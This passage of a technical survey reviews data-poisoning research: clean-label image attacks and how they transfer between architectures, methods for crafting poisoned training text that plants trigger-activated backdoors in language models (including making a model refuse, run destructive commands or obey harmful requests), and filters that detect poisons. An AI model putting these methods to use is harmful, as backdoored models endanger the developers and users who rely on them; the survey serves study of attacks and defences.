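A training step on one poison, with learning rate $\alpha$, moves the parameters by $-\alpha\, g_{\text{poison}}$. This changes the attacker's loss on the target by approximately

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} \approx -\alpha\; g_{\text{target}}(\theta) \cdot g_{\text{poison}}(\theta)$$

The attacker chooses pixel changes that make the product large and positive on the surrogate. The poison transfers if the same changes also make the product positive on the victim model. Gradients from networks with different architectures can't be compared directly because the networks have different parameters, but the product is a single number on any network. It measures how much training on one image changes the network's output on another.

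Networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn similar features, so an image that affects the target on one network will often affect it on another. Geiping and colleagues cite earlier studies in which gradient alignment carried over to other parameters and even other architectures. In one of these, *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), Demontis, Melis and colleagues tested a range of linear and non-linear classifiers and found that transfer depends mainly on how vulnerable the victim model is to attack in general and on how complex the surrogate is. A poison may therefore fail on a new architecture because that architecture is hard to poison, even for an attacker who knows it.

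Whether the poisons work on other networks also depends on the limit on pixel changes. Without a limit, the attacker could copy the target, which would work on every network. Under a tight limit, the attacker has to rely on small patterns that strongly affect the surrogate, and some of these may have no effect on other networks. This would explain why the poisons that Geiping and colleagues uploaded to Google's training service needed unusually large pixel changes.

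### A new seed

Huang and colleagues studied the effect of the seed on one photograph of a bird. They made six sets of 500 poisons, using a different seed for each set, and trained 300 victims on each set. The results for the six sets were almost identical, so an attacker who repeats the procedure can expect equally good poisons. Within each set, however, about half the victims misclassified the bird, and the attacker could not predict which ones, since all had trained on the same data with the same settings.

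Gradient matching succeeds more often, reaching a 90% success rate against ResNet-18, also with newly initialised victims. The claim about seeds is therefore well supported, as long as the victim uses the training recipe that the attacker simulated.

### Other training settings and other clean data

Huang and colleagues made poisons on a six-layer network with a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 125 images and no regularisation (which discourages a network from memorising its data). They then changed the victim's settings, using 10 target birds and 30 victims per target. Like augmentation, large changes in learning rate or batch size lowered the success rate only modestly.

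Longer training did not remove the effect either. The surrogates had trained for at most about 24 epochs, while the victims trained for 200. In a separate test with 72 victims at each poison budget, the networks fitted their training data perfectly after about 50 epochs, and the attacker's loss then levelled off. A loss below zero means the attack succeeded. The loss stayed below zero in almost all victims when 5% of the images were poisoned, and hovered around zero when 0.5% were.

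Geiping and colleagues tested victims who collect only part of the data. All five attacks succeeded when the victim trained on a random half of the poisoned ImageNet, and three of five succeeded when the victim trained on 30% of it. When the surrogate also trained on only a random part of the data, four of five attacks succeeded at half and three of five at 30%. But random subsets of one collection resemble each other and contain about the same share of poisons, so these tests don't cover a victim who mixes the poisons with photographs from a different source.

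### Other architectures

Huang and colleagues tested whether poisons transfer between their six-layer network, VGG13 and ResNet20. With 1% of images poisoned, poisons made on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on the other two networks, about as often as on ResNet20 itself (72%). Poisons made on VGG13 did much worse on ResNet20. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because VGG13 lacks batch normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal values for each batch and may keep the poisons from fitting one surrogate too closely. An attacker can therefore choose the surrogate whose poisons transfer best. However, as in most of the paper's tests, these victims trained without augmentation.

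Google's Cloud AutoML was a harder test because its training procedure is hidden. Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 with poisons made on ResNet20 and trained 20 models, two for each of 10 target birds. With 0.5% of images poisoned, the attack succeeded in just over 15% of the models, or three or four of the 20. Geiping and colleagues later succeeded in one of five runs on ImageNet. Both teams chose the same type of model from Google's menu, so they probably tested similar training procedures. Poisons can work against an unknown training procedure, but in these tests they succeeded much less often than when the teams ran the training themselves.

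### A standard test for all attacks

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues tested how much of the published success of poisoning attacks depended on convenient test conditions. They reproduced four earlier attacks in roughly their original settings, then changed one condition at a time. They ran 100 trials for each result.

Two of the attacks, feature collision and convex polytope, are targeted. Convex polytope surrounds the target's internal representation with those of several poisons. The other two are backdoors that use a small patch as the trigger. The clean-label backdoor alters correctly labelled images to make them hard for a network to recognise, then adds the patch, which the network learns to rely on instead. The hidden-trigger backdoor gives poisons internal representations similar to those of patched images, without showing the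 patch. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original setting | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Standard optimiser, normalised images, augmentation | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as victim | 4 | 88 (already used) | 80 | 18 |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 steps | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
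| Network pretrained on a different dataset | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Architecture unknown to the attacker | 4 | 16 | 86 (already the case) | 2 |

Each attack depended on different conditions. Feature collision needed an old-fashioned network and large changes to the images, some of which made the original object unrecognisable. Convex polytope still worked with small pixel changes and new pretraining data, but not with ordinary training practice or an architecture not used to craft the poisons. The clean-label backdoor transferred to another architecture but had almost no effect when the victim used augmentation.

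Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that models trained with SGD, the standard optimiser, are significantly harder to poison than those trained with Adam, a common alternative. Their figures support this only for convex polytope, which succeeded 37% of the time with Adam and 12% with SGD (19% in the main text) when both used normalisation and augmentation. Feature collision did slightly better with SGD, at 51% against 42%. Normalisation and augmentation, not SGD, reduced that attack's success.

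The unfamiliar architecture also explains only part of the decline in the last row. The hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate fell from 69% to 18% when the victim used ResNet-18 and the poisons were apparently made for that architecture, and to 2% when the attacker made them on a different one. Most of the decline therefore came from ResNet-18 being harder to poison, which fits the finding by Demontis and colleagues that the victim model's vulnerability matters.

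Poisons can also fail when the target image differs from the one used in the simulation. When Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored the target image, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 7%, and that of convex polytope fell from 88% to 40%. The luggage smuggler faces this problem because the scanner will not photograph his suitcase from exactly the angle he used in his simulation.

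The share of poisoned training images was also a poor basis for comparing attacks. With that share fixed at 1%, the clean-label backdoor's success rate rose from 6% with 5 poisons among 500 images to 92% with 500 among 50,000, while convex polytope's fell from 100% to 26%.

### Results under equal conditions

Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark gave every attack the same number of poisons and the same randomly chosen targets and images to alter, and let it change each pixel by at most 8 steps. Victims trained with SGD, normalisation and augmentation. The attacker received one ResNet-18, and the CIFAR-10 tests also included two other architectures, MobileNetV2 and VGG11.

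In one part of the benchmark, victims trained only a final classifier on top of a fixed, pretrained network, using 2,500 images of which 25 were poisons. The best attack was bullseye polytope, a refinement of convex polytope that places the target at the centre of the poisons. It succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker had the victim's pretrained network, and 8.5% on the other two architectures. Feature collision fell from 22% to 7% and convex polytope from 33% to 7%. An appendix gives somewhat lower figures for these two attacks, but the pattern is the same.

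When victims trained from scratch on 50,000 images with 500 poisons, each of the four original attacks had an average success rate below 3%. Some of these successes may have nothing to do with the poisons. Comparable clean networks in the paper misclassify 5% to 7% of test images. If those errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, such a network will give a random target one particular wrong label a little under 1% of the time. Feature collision's 1.3% success rate and convex polytope's 0.7% are therefore indistinguishable from the rate with no attack.

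Gradient matching appeared three months after the benchmark and did far better. Tom Goldstein worked on both, as well as on MetaPoison, so some of the critics were also attackers. The next table shows gradient matching's success rates, in percent, over the benchmark's 100 cases for training from scratch.

| Poisons made on | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18, tested by Geiping and colleagues | 45 | 36 | 8 | 30 |
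| One ResNet-18, tested by Schwarzschild and colleagues | 45 | 25 | 8 | 26 |
| Four ResNet-18 networks | 55 | 37 | 7 | 33 |
| Two networks of each architecture | 49 | 38 | 35 | 41 |

The first two rows agree except on MobileNetV2, where the 11-point gap could be chance with 100 trials each. Adding three surrogates of the same architecture with different seeds helped against new ResNet-18 victims but not against VGG11, which has a very different architecture. Adding surrogates of the other architectures raised success on VGG11 from 8% to 35%.

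Geiping and colleagues describe the last row as generalising across architectures, but the six surrogates included every architecture they tested the poisons on. The result shows that an attacker can prepare for several architectures at once, but doesn't show whether the poisons would work on one that wasn't among the surrogates. This may not hinder an attacker much, because few image architectures are in common use, though a service such as Google's could use one the attacker left out.

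Schwarzschild and colleagues found that making poisons on several architectures at once also helped the older attacks. With 250 poisons among 2,500 images, feature collision succeeded 93% of the time on the network the attacker had and 17% on other architectures. When the attacker used several architectures, the attack succeeded 79% of the time on the known network and 69% on others. The attacker needed to control a tenth of the victim's training data to achieve this.

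### Recent replications

Few recent papers have repeated these tests. Xu and colleagues did so most extensively, rerunning gradient matching with new seeds and adding a second architecture, VGG-13. Targets that clean networks classified very consistently received the attacker's label in only 9% or 22% of trials there, depending on which label the attacker wanted. For targets of middling difficulty, the rates were 97% and 78%. Success rates can therefore vary as much between targets as they do between architectures in the benchmark.

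In 1,135 of Xu and colleagues' 9,000 combinations of target and wanted label, a clean model already gave the target that label, so they excluded these combinations from their comparison of labels. Half of their targets were images that clean networks often misclassify, so the share would be much lower among random targets.

Their experiments confirm the claim about seeds but do not test the claim about unknown procedures. They assume that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and training scheme because, citing the 2020 benchmark, they say attacks made on surrogates "suffer a severe performance drop". The indiscriminate attack by Engstrom and colleagues still worked when the training procedure changed, but it was not a clean-label attack. Defence research also still relies on the older methods. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to clean poisoned training data, uses feature collision,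 bullseye polytope and gradient matching as its representative clean-label attacks. The evidence on how clean-label poisons transfer to unknown image architectures therefore still comes mostly from experiments in 2020 and 2021, on small images and a handful of networks.

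## Can fine-tuning data for language models be crafted the same way?

An attacker who alters an image can make each pixel slightly brighter or darker, depending on which helps in the simulated training. Text does not allow such small changes because a language model reads it as *tokens*, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary of often about 50,000 entries, with nothing in between two tokens.

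The model turns each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and an attacker can compute how the loss would change if those numbers changed. But adjusting the numbers this way produces a list that belongs to no token. The attacker can substitute the nearest real token, but the derivative only predicts the effect of small changes, and this one is much larger, so the predicted effect may not occur. Trying every alternative is impossible, since a passage of 100 tokens has about $10^{470}$ possible versions. Text also has no equivalent of the 8-step limit that keeps pixel changes hard to notice, because replacing even one token can produce a wrong word that readers notice.

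Researchers have found three ways around this. They can blend tokens during the optimisation and choose real ones at the end, leave the words of each finished text unchanged and calculate how much it contributes to training, or repeat the entire fine-tuning many times and learn from the results.

### Blending tokens

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, adapted gradient matching to text by letting each position in a poison hold a mixture of tokens. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) later presented the work under the same title at the International Conference on Learning Representations. The attacker gives every token $v$ a probability $\pi_i(v)$ at position $i$ and feeds the model the weighted average of the embeddings $e(v)$:

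$$\tilde{e}_i = \sum_{v} \pi_i(v)\, e(v)$$

Probabilities can change by small amounts, so the attacker can use derivatives again. The attacker adjusts the probabilities until training on the blended text would move the parameters in nearly the intended direction, then samples one real token for each position. Sampling may lose some of the alignment, because the attacker computed it for blended text and the victim will train on single tokens.

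The target gradient direction comes from a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens. Training on this pair directly would teach the model to answer the prompt with the response, but the victim could block this by preventing the model from repeating passages of its training data. Gradient matching keeps the complete pair out of the data, although the sample poison in the paper repeats several of its words.

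These experiments tested pretraining and did not include fine-tuning. Bouaziz and colleagues trained a surrogate, made the poisons, scattered them through the training data and trained victims from different random weights. The victims had between 135 million and 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 10 billion tokens, which is very little for a language model. The victims learned the secrets even though less than 0.005% of the tokens came from poisons, and their scores on common benchmarks did not drop significantly. Planting pairs of prompt and response tokens in random text worked much less well, and inserting the secret itself worked best.

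The poisons are easy to spot. The printed sample is a jumble of unrelated words, and an off-the-shelf text-quality classifier rated every poison as low quality.

### Tracing who used a dataset

Bouaziz and colleagues present their method mainly as a way for dataset owners to find out who has trained on their data. The owner plants the poisons before publishing the dataset. Later, the owner sends the secret prompt to a suspect model and counts how many tokens of the secret response are among the model's $\ell$ likeliest guesses. The owner chose these tokens at random from a vocabulary of $V$, so a model that never trained on the data has a chance of only $\ell/V$ of including each one. The probability of at least $t$ hits among $n$ tokens is then

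$$p = \sum_{j=t}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\left(\frac{\ell}{V}\right)^{j}\left(1-\frac{\ell}{V}\right)^{n-j}$$

In these experiments $V$ was 49,136, so a random token has about a 1 in 2,460 chance of being among the 20 likeliest guesses. The probability that 17 of 20 secret tokens would appear there by chance is about $3 \times 10^{-55}$. Bouaziz and colleagues report a probability of this order for their largest model, using four secrets of five tokens each. They also tried an existing test that checks whether a model assigns unusually high probabilities to passages from the dataset. With 1,000 real passages, it gave much weaker evidence, with a corresponding probability of 0.025. It also requires all of the model's probabilities, which commercial providers rarely reveal.

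Such a tiny probability is strong evidence that the model trained on the data, but it doesn't measure how strong a backdoor is. A secret token counts as a hit even if it is the model's twentieth guess and the model outputs something else, so these figures can't be compared with attack success rates. The owner has to know the suspect model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and the secret has to survive any later fine-tuning. Bouaziz and colleagues left transfer to other tokenizers and survival after fine-tuning for future work.

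### Editing existing documents

Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, studied an attacker who makes small edits to documents that are already in the training data. To choose the documents and the edits, they used an *influence function*, an estimate of how a trained model's behaviour would change if one training example counted for more or less. For a small edit $\delta$ to document $z$, one of $n$ training documents, the estimated change in a behaviour $f$ is

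$$\Delta f \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\big[\nabla_z \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z,\theta)\big]\,\delta$$

The term in brackets is how much the edit changes the document's gradient. The inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ converts this change into a shift in the trained parameters, and the first factor converts that shift into a change in behaviour. Rosser and colleagues approximated the Hessian layer by layer and added a constant to make it invertible. They then edited the 100 documents estimated to be most useful.

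Rosser and colleagues first tried this on CIFAR-10 photographs, where the edits can be small. Editing 100 of the 45,000 training images (0.2%) raised the probability of the wanted class in all 2,000 experiments, by 23 percentage points on average. The wanted class was the model's top prediction in 10% of experiments before the attack and 37% afterwards. The starting figure was 10% because they tried all ten classes as the wanted class for each test image, and one of the ten was always the clean model's top prediction. In the other 1,800 experiments, the attack made the wanted class the top prediction 547 times (30%).

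The victims were also unusually easy to attack. Each one started from the surrogate's parameters after nine epochs of clean training, then trained on the edited data for one more epoch. The effect generally shrank when Rosser and colleagues retrained for longer. In *Witches' Brew*, by contrast, the attack worked on victims trained from new random weights.

Rosser and colleagues tested transfer between a small ResNet and a simpler convolutional network, using three test images for each of 100 pairs of classes. Edits made on the simpler network generally had more effect on the ResNet than the other way round. The target class often gained 20 to 50 percentage points, compared with at most 10 for random noise. But the published charts show the best result for each pair of classes, so transfer is probably weaker for an average image. The researchers write in the paper's summary that the attack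 transfers across architectures, but in the discussion they call the transfer inconsistent.

The method did much worse on language. Rosser and colleagues trained a model of about 8 million parameters on 2.1 million short children's stories and tried to make it predict one animal word in place of another. Like Bouaziz and colleagues, they optimised mixtures of tokens and converted these to real tokens at the end. They changed about a tenth of the tokens in each of 100 stories and repeated the last 1,000 training steps. On average, the target animal gained more probability than the other animals, but the model's top prediction changed at only about 0.1% of the positions tested. The edited story shown in the paper is visibly garbled.

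An experiment with simple letter-shifting ciphers suggests one reason. Rosser and colleagues could make a wrong shift more likely, but the model had learned the task so well that the correct shift was still clearly the most likely. The attack mainly strengthened mistakes the model already tended to make. Even for this, they had to alter the embeddings directly, which someone who supplies text can't do. They conclude that there is no good evidence such edits would survive full pretraining or later fine-tuning.

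### Rewarding whole texts

A *generator*, a language model that writes the training data, can avoid garbled text because it produces complete sentences from the start. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, trained such a generator with a method they call Dataset Policy Gradient. They give every training text $x_i$ a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss. The weight can change by small amounts even though the words can't, so the metagradient, the derivative through the training run, exists for it. The generator's reward for a text is

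$$r(x_i) = \left.\frac{\partial\, \Phi\big(\mathcal{A}(w, D)\big)}{\partial w_i}\right|_{w=1}$$

where $D$ is the set of generated texts, $\mathcal{A}$ the simulated training and $\Phi$ the property wanted in the trained model. A positive reward means that counting this text slightly more would increase $\Phi$. Reinforcement learning then makes the generator more likely to write texts with high rewards, and the cycle starts again. Without metagradients, each simulated training run would produce only a single score for the whole dataset. Thrush and colleagues estimate that learning from such scores could take thousands of times as much computation.

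To show how precisely this controls a model, Thrush and colleagues drew a QR code in a 21-by-21 square of weights in the output layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Weights that had increased after training counted as one colour, and weights that had decreased counted as the other. The generator paraphrased Wikipedia articles, about 98,000 in each of 200 rounds. Ordinary training on the final generator's paraphrases produced a QR code that a scanner could read. They ran this experiment only once because of its cost. In a smaller version, with 42 weights that spelled "67", the texts still looked like normal paraphrases.

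Whether this worked depended on the optimiser, the rule that converts gradients into parameter changes. With SGD, a single training step changes the parameters by $-\alpha\sum_i w_i g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of text $i$. The reward for that text is then

$$r(x_i) = -\alpha\, \nabla_\theta\Phi \cdot g_i$$

This is the same kind of gradient product that measures the effect of a poisoned image after one step. Adam, which is common in language-model training, also divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large that parameter's gradients have been. The simple product does not account for this division, which lets a parameter with tiny gradients move as far as one with large gradients and makes the effect of a text depend on the other texts around it.

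The method worked when Thrush and colleagues simulated training with Adam. When they simulated it with SGD, the generated texts failed whether the target model later trained on them with Adam or SGD, so a mismatch between the simulated and actual optimizers can't be the whole explanation. It was less clear how much the number of simulated steps mattered. Only a simulation of all 96 training steps with Adam reproduced the "67" perfectly, and only on a second attempt with different articles, but simulations of 8 steps or even one achieved part of the effect.

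Thrush and colleagues also prove that their rewards closely approximate the ideal signal for the generator if batches are large and the total movement during training is small. The proof assumes SGD, which failed in practice, but they conjecture that a similar result holds for Adam.

The purpose of optimised data can be visible in the text when the goal has an obvious solution, as two other experiments show. When the goal was to improve the target model's predictions of German, Spanish, French or Italian text, the generator began to paraphrase in that language, although its instructions never mentioned translation. When the goal was to make the model predict one particular 32-character identifier, the generator learned to write out the identifier.

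These results all show control over a known target model, and Thrush and colleagues mention poisoning only as a risk. Their simulation starts from the target's actual weights, and the generator writes the entire training set. A real attacker might control 1% of the data and would have to produce the effect despite the clean examples. Nobody has yet attempted this with their method.

### Testing complete sets of poisons

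Muhamed and colleagues' method, SAILS, doesn't use derivatives. The attacker only chooses a few poisons from a pool of several hundred. Their main experiments use LoRA to fine-tune LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In three separate tasks, they try to make the model refuse harmless requests, answer harmless requests with a destructive computer command, or agree to harmful requests, in each case only when the trigger is present.

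The attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on the choice of poisons, even with the same model, clean data, trigger and number of poisons. An evaluation that tests only one random set of poisons can therefore greatly underestimate the danger.

Scoring each poison separately doesn't solve the problem, because poisons affect each other's usefulness. Muhamed and colleagues split the success $R$ of a set $S$ into separate and joint effects:

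$$R(S) = c + \sum_{i \in S} a_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S} b_{ij} + \text{effects of larger groups}$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $a_i$ is the separate effect of poison $i$, and $b_{ij}$ is the extra effect of using poisons $i$ and $j$ together. If $b_{ij}$ is negative, the two poisons' effects overlap; if it is positive, their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. Influence estimates usually supply only the $a_i$. In the refusal task, the four individually strongest poisons reached 49%, while a set built up by testing every possible addition reached 76%. This second set was at 0% with two poisons and 33% with three. Four copies of the best single poison also reached 0%.

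SAILS begins with several hundred random sets of poisons. The attacker completes a fine-tuning run with each set and measures how readily the resulting model shows the wanted behaviour. A small text model, the *scorer*, learns to predict this measurement from the wording of the poisons. It then ranks hundreds of thousands of new sets, which takes minutes, and the attacker tests only the highest-ranked ones with real runs. The attacker adds those results to the scorer's training data. Because the attacker always bases the final choice on a real run, the scorer only needs to rank one strong set near the top.

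The table compares ways of choosing the poisons in small fine-tuning runs. Its influence estimate combines TRAK, a widely used approximation, with a measure of similarity between the model's internal representations of the texts.

| Choice of poisons | Fine-tuning runs | Refusal | Command | Compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average random set | 1,500 | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| Influence estimate, best of its top sets | 10 | 42% | 47% | 31% | 40% |
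| Influence estimate, best of its top sets | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| Best random set | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| SAILS | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

The paper's main claim is an average gain of 30 percentage points over the strongest influence methods, but those methods had only 10 test runs, while SAILS had 1,500. With equal numbers of runs the gain is 21 points, which is still large. Even this may slightly overstate the advantage of SAILS, because Muhamed and colleagues report its best configuration for each task. With 1,500 test runs, ranking the sets by estimated influence gave the same average as random search. With 10, the plain gradient product that failed in the SGD simulations of Thrush and colleagues averaged 26%, about the same as a random set.

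Optimising an influence estimate harder can even weaken the attack. On a smaller model, Muhamed and colleagues enlarged the pool from 900 to 50,000 candidates. TRAK then selected poisons with higher estimated influence, but their success rate fell from 36% to 16%. With SAILS, the success rate rose from 60% to 68%. The larger pool apparently contained more texts whose influence TRAK overestimated, and SAILS could correct such errors with real training runs.

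A small test run takes about three minutes on one graphics processor if the attacker measures only the loss. The complete search for one task takes about 76 processor-hours, which Muhamed and colleagues estimate costs $75 to $150. The method also worked on models that write shell commands or shop online. In the shopping task, two poisoned examples out of 202 made the model buy a particular expensive item in 91% of tests. The best of 750 random pairs did so in 84% of tests, and the average random pair in 8.5%.

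SAILS does not make individual poisons less conspicuous. In the main tasks, the planted answers are openly wrong or harmful, and the search rewards only the attack's success. Muhamed and colleagues say they tested no active defences, such as methods that detect poisons from a model's internal activity.

### When the test runs differ from the real training

The attacker's runs can be smaller than the victim's. Muhamed and colleagues trained the scorer on about 1,500 small runs, then used it to choose poisons for fine-tuning with several times more clean data and twice as many epochs. They used about ten full-scale tests to choose among the final candidates. SAILS reached success rates of 80%, 69% and 58% in the refusal, command and compliance tasks. The strongest variant of TRAK reached 48%, 43% and 56% with a similar number of full-scale tests. A fairer baseline uses the small runs' computation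 to test 120 random sets at full scale, and the best of these reached 58%, 49% and 48%. The small runs were therefore useful, although SAILS had almost no advantage over TRAK in the compliance task.

These runs used *full-batch* training, which computes every step from the whole dataset, so each set of poisons gets one reproducible score. Ordinary victims train on random mini-batches. When Muhamed and colleagues retested their poisons with mini-batches, SAILS still had a higher average success rate than the influence baseline in every task, but results varied between seeds.

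They then doubled the clean data without adding poisons. The attack success rate fell to 0% under full-batch training but reached up to 71% on individual seeds under mini-batches. Anyone who tested only full-batch training would wrongly conclude that extra clean data removes the backdoor. Some victims remain vulnerable, but 71% is the highest result, so it doesn't indicate how many.

A different victim model is a greater obstacle. Muhamed and colleagues tested both ten sets selected on LLaMA-3-8B and ten random sets on nine other models, five from the LLaMA family and four from other developers. The best selected set beat the best random set on six of the nine models in the refusal task, six in the compliance task and four in the command task, for a total of 16 wins in 27 comparisons. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, 16 or more wins would occur about one time in five.

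They also measured these results by loss, which shows how readily the model produces the wanted text but not how often it does. Some margins were tiny, and the large ones did not all favor the selected poisons. The selected poisons did much better in the refusal task on LLaMA-3.1-8B, a close relative of the original model, but a random set did far better in the command task on Mistral-7B. The experiment suggests some transfer between close relatives but gives little reason to expect an advantage on an unrelated model. Random poisons can still work there, so an attacker who guesses the wrong model may lose the benefit of selection but still implant the backdoor.

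An attacker who can use the victim's fine-tuning service can test poisons on it directly. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, through a service that reveals neither weights nor gradients. With two poisons, 200 clean examples and a budget of 200 runs, SAILS reached 72% success. Random pairs averaged 16%, and the best of 200 random pairs reached 46%. The 72% is slightly optimistic, because it is the highest test result among ten final candidates, and success varied by about 7 points between seeds. Still, the result shows that hiding the weights doesn't prevent this kind of attack if the attacker can submit data and test the outcome.

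### What the attacker still has to know

The next table lists the knowledge each method used in its language experiments.

| | *Winter Soldier* | Infusion | Dataset Policy Gradient | SAILS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated training | Gradients at a trained surrogate | Estimated effect of edits on a nearly finished model | Up to 96 training steps | Complete fine-tuning runs |
| Tokenizer and architecture | Known, though the size may differ | Known | Known | Known, or hidden behind a service the attacker can use |
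| Starting weights | Unknown | Known from late in training | Known | Same base model, though the attacker need not see its weights |
| Other training data | Similar data | Known | None, as the attacker supplies everything | Known, or a smaller sample from the same source |
| Training settings | Similar | Known | Known, including the optimiser | Similar, though runs may be smaller |

Gradient matching in *Winter Soldier* assumes the least about an individual training run, since the victim starts from weights the attacker has never seen. The victim can also differ in size from the surrogate model used to make the poisons. Poisons made on the 1.4-billion-parameter surrogate worked better on the smallest victim than poisons made on a surrogate of that victim's size. But all these models shared a tokenizer and a basic design, so the test does not cover an attacker who knows nothing about the architecture.

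Infusion assumes an attacker who has only a stand-in for the victim model and a representative sample of its data. In the language experiments the attacker had an advantage, because the stand-in was the victim itself shortly before the end of training. The results were still weak, so this version of the method probably can't do much better on language.

SAILS needs the least access to a model's internals but the most practice runs. The attacker must repeat something like the victim's fine-tuning hundreds of times, with the same base model and similar clean data. Both are easy to obtain if the victim uses a public base model and a popular instruction dataset. The clean data may matter less than the base model, since giving the scorer information about the clean data barely improved its predictions. However, Muhamed and colleagues always drew the clean examples for the practice runs and the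 final fine-tuning from the same source, so they did not test a victim who mixes in unfamiliar data.

The most valuable information for an attacker who wants to poison fine-tuning data is therefore which base model the victim will use. Some attacks, such as Phantom Transfer, do not even need simulated training.

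## Can inspecting the dataset reveal the poison?

A victim who trains in-house can inspect every example before training starts. Few people could read 100,000 examples closely, so defenders use *data-level defences*, which are programs that check, filter or rewrite the dataset. Defenders judge a filter by its *true positive rate*, the share of poisons it flags, and its *false positive rate*, the share of clean examples it flags.

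### Why false alarms outnumber rare poisons

In a hypothetical dataset of 100,000 examples, 250 are poisons, and a filter flags 90% of the poisons and 5% of the clean examples.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| Clean examples | 4,988 | 94,762 | 99,750 |
| Total | 5,213 | 94,787 | 100,000 |

Only about 4% of the flagged examples are poisons. The odds explain why:

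$$\frac{\text{flagged poisons}}{\text{flagged clean examples}} = \frac{250}{99{,}750} \times \frac{0.90}{0.05} \approx \frac{1}{22}$$

A flag from the filter multiplies the odds that an example is poisoned by 18, but those odds start at only 1 to 399. For half of the flagged examples to be poisons, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.23%. In *Insider Training*, a study of filters for fine-tuning data, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues therefore prioritize a low false positive rate over a high true positive rate. They found it surprisingly difficult to achieve both consistently.

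False alarms matter less if the victim deletes everything flagged, which removes 5% of the clean data. But 25 poisons remain, and whether that is enough depends on the attack. The filter also gives little indication of whether the dataset contains any poison. It would flag about 5,000 examples in a clean dataset of the same size, compared with 5,213 in this one. To notice the difference, the victim would have to know the false positive rate on this kind of data to within about 0.2 percentage points.

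### Looking for unusual images

The pixels of clean-label poisons hardly differ from those of ordinary photographs, so image filters compare *representations*, the numbers a trained network's internal layers compute for each image.

In a *nearest-neighbour* check, the defender finds the images whose representations are most similar to each training image's, and removes the training image if most of these neighbours have a different label. This catches a ship that the network represents like a frog, as in feature collision, provided that most nearby images are clean frogs. If the attacker adds many such ships, they become each other's neighbours and outnumber the frogs, so the defender keeps them.

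*Activation clustering* divides the images of each class into two groups by their representations and treats an unusually small group as suspicious. It assumes that a backdoored network recognises most ships by their shape but the poisoned ones by the trigger, so the two kinds have different representations. The defender needs a network that has already learned the trigger, and the poisons must be a minority of their class.

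*Spectral signatures* also look for a minority within each class, but give every image a score:

$$s_i = \big((r_i - \bar{r}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

Here $r_i$ is the representation of image $i$, $\bar{r}$ the class average, and $v$ the direction in which the representations of that class vary most. The defender removes the images with the highest scores. This works if the poisons are the main cause of the variation along $v$. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the images have representations shifted by a distance $d$ in one direction, where clean images have variance $\sigma^2$. The variance in that direction becomes

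$$\sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,d^2$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$, 5% poisons and a shift of 3, this is about 1.43. If clean ship photographs vary more than that in some other direction, perhaps because some ships are at sea and others in harbour, $v$ will point in that direction, and the defender will delete unusual clean photographs and keep the poisons.

*SPECTRE* corrects for this natural variation. The defender estimates how much clean images vary in each direction, using statistics that a minority of bad examples cannot distort much. Rescaling the representations by this estimate gives clean images about the same variance in every direction, so the extra 0.43 stands out. This still works only if the poisons are a minority and shift the representations in a common direction. A shared trigger tends to cause such a shift, but a targeted clean-label attack has no trigger, and gradient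 matching does not require its poisons to resemble each other in the last layer.

### A 2024 defence against clean-label images

De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, proposed a filter that uses all depths of the network. They start from the observation that a successful poison must push the network's internal values towards the target's class, whatever method the attacker used to make it. At each batch-normalisation layer $i$, they record the mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ of the values in every channel, both for the single image $x$ and for all images $X_y$ of each class $y$. They then find the class that the image resembles most:

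$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\min_y \sum_i \gamma_i \Big[\beta\, D\big(\mu_i(x), \mu_i(X_y)\big) + (1-\beta)\, D\big(\sigma_i^2(x), \sigma_i^2(X_y)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is one minus the cosine similarity, and $\gamma_i$ and $\beta$ are weights. The method removes an image if the most similar class differs from the image's label.

De Gaspari and colleagues tested this on victims who train a final classifier on top of a fixed network, with only 50 clean images per class. The poisons were ship images altered to make the classifier mistake one particular frog image for a ship. They kept only attacks that succeeded without a defence, so the undefended success rate is 100%. The table gives averages over four network architectures, in percent. Classifiers trained on clean data reached 90% accuracy.

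| Filter | Success of feature collision | Success of bullseye polytope | Success of gradient matching | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 8 | 66 | 48 | 87–89 |
| Spectral signatures | 3 | 55 | 66 | 65–85 |
| De Gaspari and colleagues | 3 | 4 | 4 | 90 |

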